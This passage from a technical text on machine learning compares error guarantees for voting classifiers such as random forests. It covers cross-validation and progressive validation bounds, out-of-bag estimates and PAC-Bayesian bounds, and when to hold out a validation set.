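$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

For ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 examples, this margin is 12.2 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the same type of bound on 250 held-out examples. Cross-validation probably gives the better estimate, but its guarantee is weaker. The cross-validation bound is an early relative of the first-order bound, because an equally weighted vote of the $k$ classifiers errs at most twice as often as the randomised classifier. The bound does not cover a model retrained on all the data. Standard cross-validation includes this retraining, and Seldin describes it as a heuristic without theoretical guarantees.

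The same paper introduces *progressive validation*, which wastes fewer labels. The learner tests the current classifier on one held-out example, adds that example to the training data, retrains, and repeats with the next example. Each test is fair because the classifier has not trained on the example. After $m$ tests, the guarantee is as good as that of an ordinary validation set of $m$ examples, but the classifiers have trained on about $m/2$ more examples on average. However, the learner must retrain $m$ times and again deploy a random choice among the resulting classifiers.

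A forest's out-of-bag error is often the best estimate of its true error, while its PAC-Bayesian bound is an upper limit that may be several times higher. It makes sense to report both, labelling the first as an estimate and the second as a bound.

### When to hold out data

A team that has thousands of labeled examples and needs the lowest certified error bound should hold some out, evaluate the vote on them only once, and use the exact form of the validation-set bound. On a data set the size of Adult, removing these examples from training hardly affects the vote.

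When labels are scarce, the out-of-bag bound is often weaker than the validation-set bound. Nine of the data sets that Lorenzen and colleagues used had fewer than 1,000 examples. On these, the out-of-bag bound fell below 0.5 only once, on WDBC, while the validation-set bound did so on seven. With a few hundred labels, a forest trained on all of them will usually be more accurate, but its guarantee will often be too loose to be useful, and its users may have to settle for an out-of-bag estimate. PAC-Bayesian bounds are more useful on somewhat larger samples, where the voters are accurate enough for twice their average error to be acceptable and more labels still noticeably improve the vote.

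The number of candidate weightings mainly affects how the learner chooses among them. A PAC-Bayesian bound covers every weighting, which no list of $K$ candidates can do. A learner can therefore choose the weights by minimising the tandem bound on out-of-bag examples, then certify the vote on a modest validation set to avoid the tandem bound's factor of 4.

If retraining takes little compute, the team can measure how much holding out a validation set hurts the vote by training with and without those examples, as Lorenzen and colleagues did. It can also return the held-out examples to the training data once it has its certificate. The retrained vote will probably be better, as it was on Tic-Tac-Toe, but the certificate applies only to the original vote. A team that wants every example to contribute to a certified vote can train one ensemble on each half of the data and validate it on the other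 half, but this requires two ensembles and gives a looser bound.

Both kinds of bound can also be used on one vote, most simply by giving each half of $\delta$ and reporting the lower limit. In the running example, this raises the validation-set limit slightly, from 0.078 to 0.083, but the PAC-Bayesian limit is then available if an unlucky validation set gives a higher one. Langford's summary of his thesis, *Quantitative Prediction Bounds*, mentions a tighter way to combine bounds from training and test data, which can improve on either bound alone.
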